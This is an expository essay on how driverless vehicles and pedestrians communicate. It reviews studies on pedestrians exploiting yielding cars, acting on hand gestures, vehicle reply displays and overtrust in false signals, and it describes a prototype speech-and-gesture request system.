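Pedestrians cannot be sure a car will yield. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that Millard-Ball's argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. While driverless and human-driven cars share the road, people may wait until they are sure a car has detected them.

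A few human drivers are enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that one car in 100 has a human driver, that pedestrians can't tell which, and that human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 times. Even if the driverless cars are perfect, the chance q that a car fails to yield is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high for stepping out to be worthwhile when C is a million. Driverless cars are not perfect, though. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's taxis and pedestrians and cyclists.

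The law can discourage people even when q is zero. If a jaywalking fine is as unwelcome as losing five hours (18,000 seconds) and stepping out saves five seconds, a one in 3,600 chance of a fine cancels the benefit. But fines can't do this at a crossing where pedestrians have priority. People who start to cross there without waiting for cars are using a right they already had, so it would be odd to call that exploitation.

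Habit matters too, though it may not last. In the first virtual-reality experiment, most participants slowed soon after seeing the car and let it pass. Those who crossed before the car usually did so in later trials, once they had seen how it behaved. Nobody had told the participants the car was autonomous, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if they knew.

Courtesy also makes people give way when they don't have to. In Wang and colleagues' study of shared spaces in Sydney, pedestrians in two encounters moved onto the lawn to make more room for the vehicle, and in three they apologised for being in its way. However, a person was visibly driving the vehicle, and people may not apologise to an empty car.

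Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads* describes a theory called virtual bargaining, in which drivers and pedestrians settle many encounters by unwritten rules. Roughly, people do what they think both sides would have agreed to if they had time to discuss it. A driver might let somebody with heavy shopping cross in the rain, and the same pedestrian might let an ambulance pass. If the theory is right, pedestrians would not take priority every time they could, but a vehicle would need to follow the same unwritten rules to keep their cooperation.

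### Negotiating by movement

Pedestrians can also watch what the car does before they commit to crossing. They can put one foot on the road, see whether the car slows, and step back if it doesn't. Tran and colleagues report that pedestrians still rely mainly on seeing a vehicle slow, stop or edge forward.

Braking early makes it easier to see that a car is giving way. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 30 km/h and both stop there, but the first starts braking 30 m away and the second waits until 17 m. At 17 m, the first car has already slowed to 23 km/h, while the second is still travelling at 30 km/h. The first car takes 7.2 seconds to cover the last 30 m and the second takes 5.6, so braking early delays the passengers by 1.6 seconds.

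Stopping short gives the pedestrian some protection as well as information. If a car stops 5 m before the crossing and then sets off at 2 m/s², it takes 2.2 seconds to reach the pedestrian's path. At a normal walking pace, the pedestrian can cover about 3 m in that time, or roughly one lane. Edging forward reduces the gap and suggests that the car is about to go.

In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues tested how 22 people interpreted 15 kinds of approach by a car. In two of them, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h within three seconds and then kept rolling. In another, the car stood 6 m away and jerked forward whenever the participant looked at it or came close to the kerb. More participants thought the car was reacting to their presence in these cases than when it travelled at a steady speed.

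Participants were less likely to think a car was responding to them when its movements were openly hostile. When a car accelerated towards them, they often blamed negligence, and one person concluded that it had been slowing for something else. Accelerating to refuse a request is therefore unclear as well as dangerous. Milder acceleration can be confusing too. Of three cars that took the same time to arrive and had the same final speed of 15 km/h, the one that had sped up surprised twice as many people as either of the others. Several people said its slow start had confused them. Participants saw each approach only once and expected to cross if they could, so the study is stronger evidence that people read meaning into a car's movements than that they interpret them correctly.

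How much a car slows also matters. In the first two virtual-reality experiments by Camara, Dickinson and Fox, the car never went below 15 km/h, and participants crossed first in 18 of 185 encounters (10%). Most did not treat a car halving its speed as giving way. In the third experiment, the car could slow to 4 km/h, and participants crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters (34%). The researchers attribute the difference to speed, though the third experiment also used a smaller vehicle on a path in a park.

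### Edging through a crowd

Edging forward is more controversial when people are already in front of the vehicle. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked whether software should ever "edge through" pedestrians, at the risk of injuring someone who did not move. Of the 125 people and organisations that responded, around 60 strongly opposed it and around 30 argued for it, mostly with limits.

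Charles Fox, who helped develop sequential chicken, told the commissions that a vehicle must be able to make a "credible threat" of a collision or some milder penalty. The self-driving company Wayve thought vehicles would probably need to edge through pedestrians in most city centres. Deafblind UK would accept this only if the vehicle always stopped before touching anyone, because some people cannot detect a vehicle or move out of its way. The Freight Transport Association opposed edging through pedestrians who were standing still.

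Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact. That distinction seems right, but pedestrians who know the vehicle will stop have less reason to move. Camara and Fox suggest relying on the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. They cite research that puts the boundary of personal space at about 1.2 m. Soni and Fox think the same discomfort may partly explain their three-second estimate, because their model counted a near miss as a crash.

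Discomfort is much better than injury, but it affects some people more than others. A confident teenager may enjoy making a car stop a metre away, while somebody with a walking frame may be frightened and unable to hurry. Camara and Fox also say it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal.

### Different thresholds for "stop" and "go"

A vehicle can be wrong about a request in two ways. It can obey a request that nobody made, or ignore one that somebody did. Let p be the probability that the request is real, W the cost of wrongly obeying and M the cost of wrongly ignoring it. Obeying has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and ignoring has an expected cost of pM. The vehicle should obey when the first is smaller, which means when

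p > W ÷ (W + M)

Wrongly obeying a "stop" gesture usually causes a delay of a few seconds. Ignoring a real one could be serious, because the pedestrian may be about to step out or may have seen a danger that the vehicle has not detected. With "go", wrongly obeying is the more dangerous mistake. A vehicle that moves off because it has mistaken another movement for a wave may hit a person who was about to cross, while one that stays put after being waved on only makes everyone wait a little longer.

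The table shows how the threshold changes. All the penalties are invented, and are given in seconds of delay so that they can be compared.

| Response | W, wrongly obeying | M, wrongly ignoring | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop": brake gently | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| "Stop": brake hard | 255 | 500 | 34% |
| "Go": creep forward at walking pace or less | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| "Go": move off normally | 10,000 | 5 | 99.95% |

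The 255 seconds for braking hard includes the risk that a following car runs into the back of the vehicle. The 10,000 seconds for moving off normally is based on an assumed one in 100 chance of an injury that people would give up a million seconds to avoid. Other figures would give other thresholds, but under any reasonable estimate the vehicle should need far more confidence to move off than to brake gently.

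Whether a car should act on a gesture depends as much on the response it would make as on the gesture itself. The invented detector in the previous section was right about one time in three, which would justify gentle braking but not quite hard braking. After three further checks, it was right 94% of the time, which would justify creeping forward but not moving off normally. Creeping is less risky because a car at 3 km/h can stop in well under a metre, even with half a second's delay. If the pedestrian stays put, the car has more evidence that the wave was real and can gradually speed up.

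Gentle braking also leaves the car with more choices. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h cuts its comfortable stopping distance from 17 m to 8 m. It can then finish stopping if the person comes forward, or speed up again if they were only waving to a friend.

But a 1% threshold is too low to apply without limits. A car that braked for every slight chance of a "stop" gesture would brake for people adjusting their hats, and the delays would add up. It would also be easy to exploit, because raising a hand from the pavement carries almost no risk. A car could reduce both problems by slowing, stopping only if there was further evidence that somebody needed it to, and moving on after a few seconds if nobody crossed and the way was clear.

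### When the vehicle has no choice

None of these thresholds applies once somebody is in the car's path. Camara and Fox divide the distance between the car and the pedestrian into three zones. In the farthest zone, the pedestrian can still get clear without help. In the closest, neither side can prevent a collision. In the middle one, which they call the trust zone, the car can still stop but the pedestrian can't get out of the way in time.

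A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to cross the path of a car 2 m wide. At 30 km/h, the car covers 12 m in that time. If it takes half a second to react and the road is dry, it needs about 9 m to stop, so the trust zone runs from about 9 to 12 m. A pedestrian who steps out when the car is that far away may be rude, careless or trying to provoke it, but the car still has to brake.

When a pedestrian waves a car on, the wave is good evidence that they intend to wait, but little evidence of what a child beside them or a cyclist coming from behind will do. The pedestrian may not have checked for either, and may change their mind. The vehicle has to establish for itself that the way is clear before it moves, and keep checking as it goes. A request can change the vehicle's estimate of how likely somebody is to cross or wait, but the vehicle remains responsible for what it does next.

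## What should the vehicle reply, and does a reply help?

If a car brakes after a pedestrian raises a hand, the pedestrian has only a partial answer, because the car may have stopped anyway. If it drives on, the pedestrian can't tell whether it detected the gesture and didn't yield or missed the gesture altogether. The most direct test of whether a displayed reply helps is the virtual-reality experiment by Epke and colleagues, who tried the gesture and the reply separately and together.

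### The "I SEE YOU" experiment

The participants were 26 students and doctoral candidates at Delft University of Technology, 22 of them men, with an average age of 26. Each wore a headset and a motion-tracking suit that let them see their own virtual arms when they looked down. They stood at the kerb of a pedestrian crossing while two driverless cars approached, 1.3 seconds apart. They had to let the first car pass, then take one step forward when they felt it was safe to cross, either before or after the second car passed.

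Each participant did ten trials in each of four conditions, in random order: neither gesture nor message, message only, gesture only, and both. The second car could yield in five of the ten trials, and in the two gesture conditions it yielded only if the participant raised a hand.

After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how hard the car had been to predict and how sure they were that it would see them. At the end they ranked the four conditions.

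| Measure | Neither | Message only | Gesture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a raised hand | 3.5% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 68.7% |
| Difficulty of predicting a car that yielded | 4.42 | 2.81 | 4.09 | 2.44 |
| Difficulty of predicting a car that did not yield | 4.80 | 4.45 | 5.73 | 5.00 |
| Sureness of being seen by a car that yielded | 6.80 | 8.02 | 6.78 | 8.16 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 3.46 | 1.73 | 3.42 | 1.35 |

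Participants liked two-way communication best, but most of the improvement came from the car's message. When the car yielded, adding its message to the pedestrian's gesture made the car 1.65 points easier to predict, while adding the gesture to the message made it only 0.37 points easier. A gesture with no reply ranked barely above no communication.

The preference for having both messages and gestures is still striking, because the car stopped less often in that condition. It yielded in half of the message-only trials, but given how often people gestured, it would have yielded in only about a third of the trials with both. People seem to have valued being able to ask, or at least enjoyed it.

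People also stopped signalling sooner when the car replied. When the car yielded, they lowered their hands an average of 2.85 seconds after it passed the 50 m mark if it displayed the message, and 3.66 seconds after if it didn't. There was no significant difference when the car drove on, since the display was then dark in both conditions.

Participants found it confusing to raise a hand and get no response. A car that didn't yield was significantly harder to predict in the gesture-only condition than in the condition with neither gestures nor a display. With both, it was easier to predict on average than with gestures alone, perhaps because participants had learned that a car about to stop would light its display, so they took a dark display to mean that the car wouldn't stop. Epke and colleagues expect unanswered gestures to cause the same confusion on real roads if only some brands of vehicle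 respond to them.

The system also detected raised hands in about 3% of the trials in which gestures weren't allowed. It counted a hand as raised if the upper arm was more than 45° from the body, the elbow was bent by more than 60° or the hand was above the elbow, so a person adjusting the headset could have triggered it. Other detections may have been real gestures by people who had forgotten which block they were in. None of these detections affected the experiment, because the car ignored hands in those blocks, but on a street false detections could make a vehicle stop unnecessarily.

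### Would people gesture without an invitation?

In Nottingham, only about 3% of pedestrians made a gesture other than a thank-you. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between that figure and the 70% rate in Epke and colleagues' experiment. The researcher had explained that raising a hand would show that the participant wanted to cross, and before each gesture block told participants that they could do it but did not have to. This still invited them to gesture, and with ten near-identical trials ahead, they had good reason to try it. Epke and colleagues accept that some may have been experimenting. Gesturing was also rewarded, because in those blocks the car stopped only for people who raised a hand.

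The timing of the gestures suggests the same. In about half of the trials, participants raised a hand before the car was close enough to respond. They used the gesture more like the button at a crossing with traffic lights, rather than waiting to see whether the car would slow before asking it to, as a pedestrian might with a driver.

On the other hand, the participants had little to gain from stopping the car, since they weren't going anywhere. A pedestrian in the rain has a better reason to raise a hand. The 70% is therefore a reasonable guide to what people might do once they know that gestures work, but not to what they would do in front of an unfamiliar vehicle.

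Participants' average trust that self-driving vehicles would respond to hand gestures rose from 5.15 to 6.77 out of 10, but their trust in self-driving vehicles generally didn't change significantly.

### Do pedestrians expect an answer?

*Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) cites Colley and colleagues as showing that pedestrians may expect an acknowledgement when they start an exchange. Colley's study put 20 people, with an average age of about 26, at a virtual crossing without traffic lights, where a driverless car displayed the German for "Stopping" on its windscreen and stopped for them.

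Participants had to either stay on the kerb and wave the car through or cross and thank it, depending on the scenario. The car either did not respond or replied "Thank you" to the wave and "You're welcome" to the thanks. Each participant experienced both scenarios with and without a reply, and with and without a group of people across the road. In two further trials, a human driver made the gestures instead.

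| Average rating | With a reply | Without a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness (1 to 7) | 5.79 | 4.63 |
| Politeness (1 to 7) | 5.61 | 4.38 |
| Clarity (1 to 7) | 6.25 | 5.78 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 2.95 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 2.60 | 2.32 |

All of these differences were significant. Replies also increased trust in the car, and participants thought slightly better of its developers. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's opinion of unrelated ones. The average ranks imply that 19 of the 20 participants put communication with replies first.

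The paper's abstract describes the replies as "highly necessary", but participants rated their necessity at an average of 4.47 out of 7, not far above the midpoint, compared with 6.82 for the "Stopping" message. They rated the replies much higher for appropriateness, at 6.06.

The study is also weak evidence that people expect a reply before they have experienced one. Colley and colleagues told participants to gesture in every trial, and the car replied in some of them. One participant said that something seemed to be missing when the car didn't react "after I experienced it otherwise", so that expectation came from the experiment. The comment still suggests that once some vehicles reply, people will notice when others don't.

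The two replies also serve different purposes. "You're welcome" is purely polite, because the pedestrian is already crossing by then. In 68 of 80 crossings, participants reached the other side so soon after the car stopped that they must have set off while it was still moving. "Thank you" can confirm to a pedestrian who has waved the car on that the car has understood the gesture and is about to go.

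A working system would have replied less reliably. The motion sensor recognised only 133 of the 200 gestures, and an experimenter had to trigger the replies to the other 67 by hand. When the sensor missed a gesture, it was often because the person had made it indistinctly.

### Seen, understood, yielding, refused

A reply can mean several things, and each gives the pedestrian a different amount to rely on.

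| Reply | What the vehicle has to know | What the pedestrian can infer | What they can't infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Somebody is there | The vehicle has detected them | That it knows what they want or will stop |
| Understood | That person has asked for something | They don't need to repeat the signal | That it will agree |
| Yielding | It has decided to stop and is able to | This vehicle intends to let them go first | That the other lanes are clear |
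| Refused | It has understood and is going first | They should wait | That the next vehicle will refuse too |

Clérigo and colleagues argue that a system should report both what it recognised and whether the vehicle accepted or rejected the request. The distinction matters most when the vehicle drives on. A pedestrian whose gesture wasn't recognised might reasonably repeat it more clearly, but one whose request was refused should keep still, because waving again won't help and another step could be dangerous.

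"Seen" is the easiest reply for a vehicle to give, but it is also the one pedestrians can most easily misread. People already misread drivers in the same way. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?*, describe an analysis of 56 crashes at intersections between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by wrongly assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. De Winter and Dodou also cite an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues in which eye contact from the driver made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting.

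Epke and colleagues' display would have encouraged the same inference. The words "I SEE YOU" describe detection, but the car displayed them if and only if it was yielding. After a few trials, a participant could correctly take them to mean "I am stopping for you". That participant would be in danger if another manufacturer's cars displayed the same words to everyone they detected. To find out what the words conveyed on their own, the experiment would have needed some trials in which the car displayed "I SEE YOU" and drove on.

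One solution is for the car to signal first that it is yielding and later that it has seen the pedestrian. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) tested this with 24 people, who watched videos of an approaching car. When the car was 60 m away, a light bar on the bumper began to pulse, meaning "I am yielding". At 25 m, part of the windscreen lit up and tracked the pedestrian's position, meaning "I have seen you". Participants decided faster and understood the car better with the second light than with the bumper light alone. The second light also worked better than a progress bar that showed when the car would stop.

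The car in the videos was travelling at 50 km/h and began braking 45 m away. When the windscreen lit up, the car had been braking for about 1.7 seconds and had slowed to roughly 35 km/h. The "seen" message therefore appeared when the car was already visibly slowing. The windscreen light never appeared on a car that wasn't yielding, so this study doesn't show how people would interpret the light alone either.

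A moving vehicle should probably not display "seen" unless it is yielding. Once it has stopped, the message is safer and more useful, because a pedestrian about to cross in front of the vehicle wants to know that it has detected them.

### Vehicles that gesture back

Judging by one experiment, people find a car's refusals to yield harder to interpret than its offers to yield. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *It Must Be Gesturing Towards Me*, displayed eight animated hand gestures on a virtual driverless car, four meaning that it was yielding and four that it wasn't. They compared these with green and red lights and with a car that had no display.

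The 31 participants sat wearing headsets and held down a button to walk. The car always slowed from 43 to 14 km/h before either stopping or carrying on, so participants could tell little from its motion until the end. They earned extra money for crossing promptly when the car yielded and for getting across unharmed when it didn't. Each participant saw every design three times, for a total of 93 encounters per design.

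| Display | Misread a car that was yielding | Misread a car that was not yielding | Hit by a car that was not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Lights | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Best gesture | 1% | 9% | 8% |
| Worst gesture | 8% | 25% | 31% |

The worst refusal was a wave, which participants mistook for a greeting or for the gesture drivers use to beckon people across. It more than doubled the collision rate compared with no display. One participant said that from a distance the two waves looked exactly the same. Another crossed immediately the first time they saw the refusing wave and did not expect to be hit. The collision rate was higher than the misreading rate partly because participants reported the car's intention after crossing, when some already knew what it was.

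The collision rates are much higher than they would be on a real street, because a car that slows to 14 km/h looks as though it is yielding, participants had money at stake, and nobody could get hurt. The comparison between gestures is more reliable, because the car moved the same way for all of them. It suggests that a refusal needs a shape that people can't mistake for a welcome. Several participants wanted the refusal gesture to be still, since a moving hand suggests that somebody should move.

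Most participants said they knew at once that a hand gesture was meant for pedestrians, whereas some couldn't tell whether a light was an instruction, a brake light or decoration. They also judged how polite the gestures were. One participant felt hurried by the beckoning wave, and another felt forced by it. In a follow-up survey with 353 valid responses, that wave scored highest overall among the yielding gestures because people found it clear and familiar, but it came third for politeness.

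The car in Chang and colleagues' experiment gestured unprompted, so the experiment tested the form of a message rather than a reply. Epke and colleagues suggest that the vehicle return the pedestrian's own gesture. That might work for a thumbs-up, but it would work badly for a palm raised to stop the car, because a car that displays a palm in return appears to be telling the pedestrian to stop. Chang and colleagues used a palm as one of the car's refusals.

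Studies disagree on the best form of message. In a survey reported in *Vehicle-To-Pedestrian Communication Feedback Module* (Schmidt-Wolf and Feil-Seifer, 2022), participants preferred symbols to text, lights and projections on the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues' respondents generally found designs with text the clearest. People may like a symbol even if its meaning takes longer to learn.

### Doesn't braking already answer?

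De Winter and Dodou set out the case against external interfaces in general. The first argument is that pedestrians don't need a display, because they mostly decide by watching what a vehicle does. Explicit signals are rare, and people manage when they can't see the driver.

Their second argument is that designers disagree about what the displays should show. A review had counted 70 concepts by mid-2019, and researchers still dispute the colours, the wording and whether to use text at all. The third is that displays can do harm by distracting people, confusing them or making them rely too much on a message. In one study on busy streets, pedestrians often didn't notice the light strip on the car. In another, they looked at the car no more often when it had a display.

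Against this, De Winter and Dodou argue that a vehicle can reveal its plan before its motion shows it. They cite a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues in which 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car began braking 35 m away, and its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 m. People felt safe sooner with a display, and the benefit was largest when it changed at 50 m, before the car began to slow. 23 of the 28 participants ranked a car with no display below all four displays.

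They add that displays can show whether the vehicle is driving itself and what it has detected, as well as that it intends to stop. They also argue that eye contact matters, even if it isn't essential, and that motion can mislead. In one study, a car moved sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop, but many people thought it was avoiding them or that somebody had made an error.

Most of these arguments are about vehicles that make announcements. The case for a reply is narrower, and it faces a strong objection that the car's motion already tells the pedestrian enough. If a pedestrian raises a hand and the car brakes early and firmly, a message adds little that the pedestrian needs. Braking is also harder to fake than a message, and it requires no reading.

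A car's braking takes time to become obvious. If a car travelling at 30 km/h starts braking at 2 m/s² when it is 23 m from a pedestrian, after one second it has slowed to 23 km/h and is 15.7 m away, instead of the 14.7 m it would have been without braking. The pedestrian has to notice that 1 m difference while looking at the car almost head-on, whereas a display can change at once.

Pedestrians also can't tell from the car's motion whether it has refused or failed to notice, because in both cases it keeps going. Motion doesn't help much either when the car has already stopped and the pedestrian waves it on. Until the car moves, they don't know whether it has understood, and if it moves without warning, they may wonder whether it has seen them.

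The objection about attention applies less to replies than to announcements. The people who overlooked displays on busy streets hadn't asked the car for anything, whereas somebody who has just raised a hand is probably looking at the car. A display that stays dark until somebody signals would also compete for attention less often than one that announces every manoeuvre. Colley and colleagues warn that pedestrians in real traffic could still miss a reply.

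### When the message and the motion disagree

A more serious worry is overtrust, when pedestrians rely on a message without checking that the vehicle's motion matches it. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues in which a light strip signalled that a car would stop. The signal was reliable until the 19th encounter, when the strip lit up and the car kept going. Many participants stepped onto the road, and some walked into the car. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that this could happen on a real street if a car failed to detect one pedestrian but signalled that it was stopping for another.

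*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) measured the effect of a false signal without first building up trust over so many encounters. The 149 participants watched online videos of a small and a large driverless vehicle in a shared space and rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. Each vehicle had no light, a static light or a moving light that meant it was yielding.

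| Light | Small vehicle yields | Small vehicle keeps going | Large vehicle yields | Large vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 1.66 |
| Static | 4.17 | 2.22 | 4.17 | 1.89 |
| Moving, meaning "yielding" | 5.75 | 3.55 (false) | 5.67 | 3.54 (false) |

The false light made people almost as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that kept going as in front of one that yielded without a light. It also made them feel safer. People who said the light had helped them decide tended to be more willing to cross, with correlations of 0.81 for the small vehicle and 0.73 for the large one.

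Even with the moving light on, people were about two points less willing to cross when the vehicle kept going than when it yielded, so its motion still mattered. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Dey and colleagues with a real car, in which pedestrians relied mainly on the car's motion when the light contradicted it. These results are compatible if people weigh both signals, and give more weight to the message when it has always been right or when the motion is hard to judge. People are also less cautious when they rate a video than when they step into the road.

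None of these experiments tested whether a reply produces more overtrust than an announcement, but it plausibly would. A pedestrian who raises a hand and gets "YIELDING" back has reason to think the vehicle has made a commitment to them in particular. Epke and colleagues worry that people may eventually become so used to the exchange that they raise a hand and cross without waiting for the reply.

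The main benefit of a display therefore conflicts with its main danger. De Clercq and colleagues' display helped most when it changed 15 m before the car began to brake. At 30 km/h, a car takes 1.8 seconds to cover 15 m, and during that time a pedestrian cannot tell a true message from a false one. A pedestrian who set off at once would be 2.5 m into the road before the car's braking could confirm the message.

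A vehicle that replies should therefore start braking by the time it displays "yielding", as Epke and colleagues' car did. This gives up some of the time an earlier message could save, but it lets the pedestrian check the message against the car's movement. The vehicle should also treat the message as binding unless stopping would be more dangerous, because someone may already have stepped into the road in response by the time the display is switched off.

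### Outside virtual reality

Some researchers have tested displays on real vehicles, which add weather, glare and the possibility of injury. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, used a car with a hidden driver in an underground car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan. Their 32 participants were aged 23 to 68, older than in most of the virtual-reality studies. They crossed in front of the car 20 times, at first with a dummy driver who gestured "After you", then with nobody visible and no display. In the last ten trials, the car displayed a Japanese message meaning that it was not moving.

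The message appeared once the car had stopped, and blinked twice before the car set off again. Halfway through those ten trials, the researchers explained that the message meant the car had detected the pedestrian and would stay stopped. They thought people might otherwise take it to mean that the car had broken down. After the explanation, participants found the car easier to understand and predict, and their hesitation fell to about the level they had reported with the gesturing driver. Practice may account for part of this, because everyone did the conditions in the same order. The car also never exceeded 8 km/h.

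This is encouraging for simple replies, since a short explanation turned an ambiguous message into a useful acknowledgement. But a manufacturer can't brief every pedestrian, and those who haven't heard the explanation may still find the message ambiguous.

Opinions from longer or busier trials are favourable but mixed. De Winter and Dodou describe a trial in which an automated shuttle in ordinary traffic displayed its intentions and its awareness of other road users. Of the people interviewed, 17 thought these displays necessary, eight thought them helpful but unnecessary, and five saw no need for them. Sixteen said the displays made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 noticed no difference.

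*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) reported an outdoor experiment in Japan with 20 participants and a real automated vehicle that either stopped or drove past. An experimenter operated the display, which came on at a set point before the vehicle carried out an action chosen in advance. Neither this vehicle nor Liu and Hirayama's car changed its message in response to a gesture. Both experiments tested how people deal with a display on a real vehicle, so they don't show whether a reply to a pedestrian's gesture would help as much there as it seemed to in Delft.

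## Has the whole exchange been made to work with a real vehicle?

It has, but only as a demonstration with a pedestrian wearing a headset. Clérigo and colleagues built a system in which a person asks a real autonomous vehicle to do something, the vehicle decides, and the person gets an answer. It ran outdoors in Aveiro, Portugal, on a PIXKIT 2.0, a development kit for self-driving vehicles. Epke and colleagues had earlier tried two-way communication with a virtual car, and people said they preferred it.

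The pedestrian wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2, an augmented reality headset that adds images to the wearer's view of the street. They also carried a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that connected the headset to the vehicle's radio network.

### Following one request

Suppose a woman at the kerb wants the vehicle to stop, and says "Car, stop".

1. The headset's microphone picks up her voice and sends the sound to the computer she is carrying.
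2. That computer, or a server nearby, turns the sound into text.
3. The software checks for the word "car", which separates requests from ordinary conversation. It then assigns the sentence to one of five intents: stop, proceed, slow down, wait for more pedestrians or avoid an obstacle. If its confidence is below 0.8, it sends nothing.
4. The intent goes to the vehicle by radio, in a standard European format for announcing events on the road.
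5. The vehicle checks whether stopping is safe and feasible, and accepts or rejects the request.
6. The answer comes back by radio, and the headset displays it on a panel that seems to float about a metre in front of her.
7. The vehicle brakes or carries on.

If she raises a palm instead, the headset tracks 26 points on her hand and identifies the gesture on its own. The later steps are the same.

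The pedestrian can ask the vehicle to stop but cannot tell it how hard to brake or where to steer. Clérigo and colleagues left those decisions to the vehicle because people outside it should not be responsible for planning its path. They also recommend that the vehicle's reply distinguish at least four states, so that the pedestrian never has to guess what silence means.

| State | What it tells the woman at the kerb | What she can do |
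|---|---|---|
| Input received | The system has picked up something she said or did | Wait instead of repeating herself |
| Intent recognised | It took her to mean "stop" | Correct it if it is wrong |
| Request accepted or rejected | The vehicle will stop, or won't | Prepare to cross, or stay where she is |
| Response in progress | The vehicle is acting on its decision | Check that its motion agrees |

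Nobody has tested these four states on pedestrians. They would also be hard to fit into the 2.7 seconds available in the 30 km/h encounter, because the pedestrian would have to read several messages while watching the car. A short sound might be enough to signal "input received".

### Matching a gesture to a template

The headset recognises a still gesture, such as a raised palm, from the position of the hand. Moving gestures are harder to recognise because people perform them at different speeds, so the software uses dynamic time warping to compare the latest hand movement with stored examples.

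Take a "slow down" gesture in which the hand moves downwards. To keep the example small, suppose the software records only the height of the hand in centimetres. The template has four frames:

30, 20, 10, 0

The woman makes the same movement more slowly, so her version has six:

30, 28, 20, 12, 10, 0

Comparing the two frame by frame works badly. The differences over the first four frames are 0, 8, 10 and 12, which add up to 30, and two of her frames have nothing to match. Dynamic time warping lets one frame match several, provided that the order stays the same and the first and last frames match each other. Her 30 and 28 can both match the template's 30, and her 12 and 10 can both match its 10:

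| Her frame | 30 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template frame | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is now 4. The best match against a template for a rising hand (0, 10, 20, 30) totals 96. If the threshold is 20, the software accepts "slow down" and rejects the rising hand. The real templates use 11 points on the hand in every frame, and the researchers set each threshold by trial. With a higher threshold, the software accepts sloppier gestures but also more movements not meant as gestures.

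A drawback of warping is that it deliberately ignores most differences in speed. A frantic "slow down" and a leisurely one can match the template equally well, although the first may be more urgent. Hand speed was the most informative feature in the Leeds classifier, which used ordinary video.

The headset is within arm's length of the hand, so it avoids one of the main problems for cameras on vehicles, which is distance. It can track individual fingers that a camera 40 m away could barely detect. This should make gestures much easier to recognize, but Clérigo and colleagues report no accuracy figures for them.

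### What people want to say to a car

The researchers also surveyed 124 people online about which displays, spoken commands and gestures they would want. Respondents watched or listened to examples, rated them from 1 to 7 and ranked them. Ninety-four were men, 76% were aged 20 to 24, and all but seven answered in Portuguese.

The raised palm was the top-rated gesture, with a mean of 5.87, and 42.7% ranked it first. Among the spoken commands, "Car, slow down" and "Car, stop" had almost the same rating, at 5.27 and 5.20, but 67.7% ranked "stop" first and only 10.5% chose "slow down". People may consider both useful, but most would choose "stop" if they could have only one.

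They were least keen on detailed requests. "Car, go around that" averaged 4.30, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, and the circling arm movement for the same request averaged 3.62. Four people commented that such commands were ambiguous or put the pedestrian in charge of directing traffic. Some pedestrians seem not to want to give a car detailed orders or take orders from one.

Participants preferred displays that described the vehicle. An arrow on the road showing where it was heading averaged 5.73 for clarity, and a "VEHICLE APPROACHING" warning averaged 5.70. A virtual crosswalk labelled "SAFE TO CROSS" averaged 5.27, significantly lower than both. Eighteen people objected to the plain traffic lights in two of the designs and asked for pedestrian symbols, because an unmarked green light could be meant for the car.

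In another task, participants chose which of the nine gestures should accompany each of three spoken commands. They picked the expected gesture in 316 of 372 cases (84.9%), compared with 11% by chance. Clérigo and colleagues propose comparing speech with gesture as a safety check. If the two match, the system's confidence increases, and if they conflict, it asks again or does nothing.

A strict version of that check would reject many sensible requests. For "stop", 17 of the 124 participants chose a gesture other than the raised palm, including ten who chose two raised palms. If the check accepted any gesture that means holding back, slowing or reversing, 122 of the 124 choices would match the spoken "stop". This looser check would make sense for "stop" requests, because braking by mistake is usually safer than failing to brake.

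"Go ahead" needs to be handled more strictly. Four participants paired it with a raised palm, which would be dangerous if the vehicle acted on the words alone. One participant pointed out that "go ahead" could be addressed to another pedestrian, in which case the palm would mean that the vehicle should wait. Others may have picked the wrong video, because the gestures appeared in a different order than earlier in the survey.

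### How fast and how accurately it understands

Clérigo and colleagues timed the speech system with a smaller speech model on a computer that a pedestrian could carry, and with a larger model on a server connected by 5G. The network delay in the table is the total time minus the time taken by the other steps.

| | Carried computer | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone delay, plus the network for the server | 166 ms | about 301 ms |
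| Turning speech into text | 184 ms | 124 ms |
| Finding the intent | about 15 ms | about 15 ms |
| Total | 366 ms | 440 ms |
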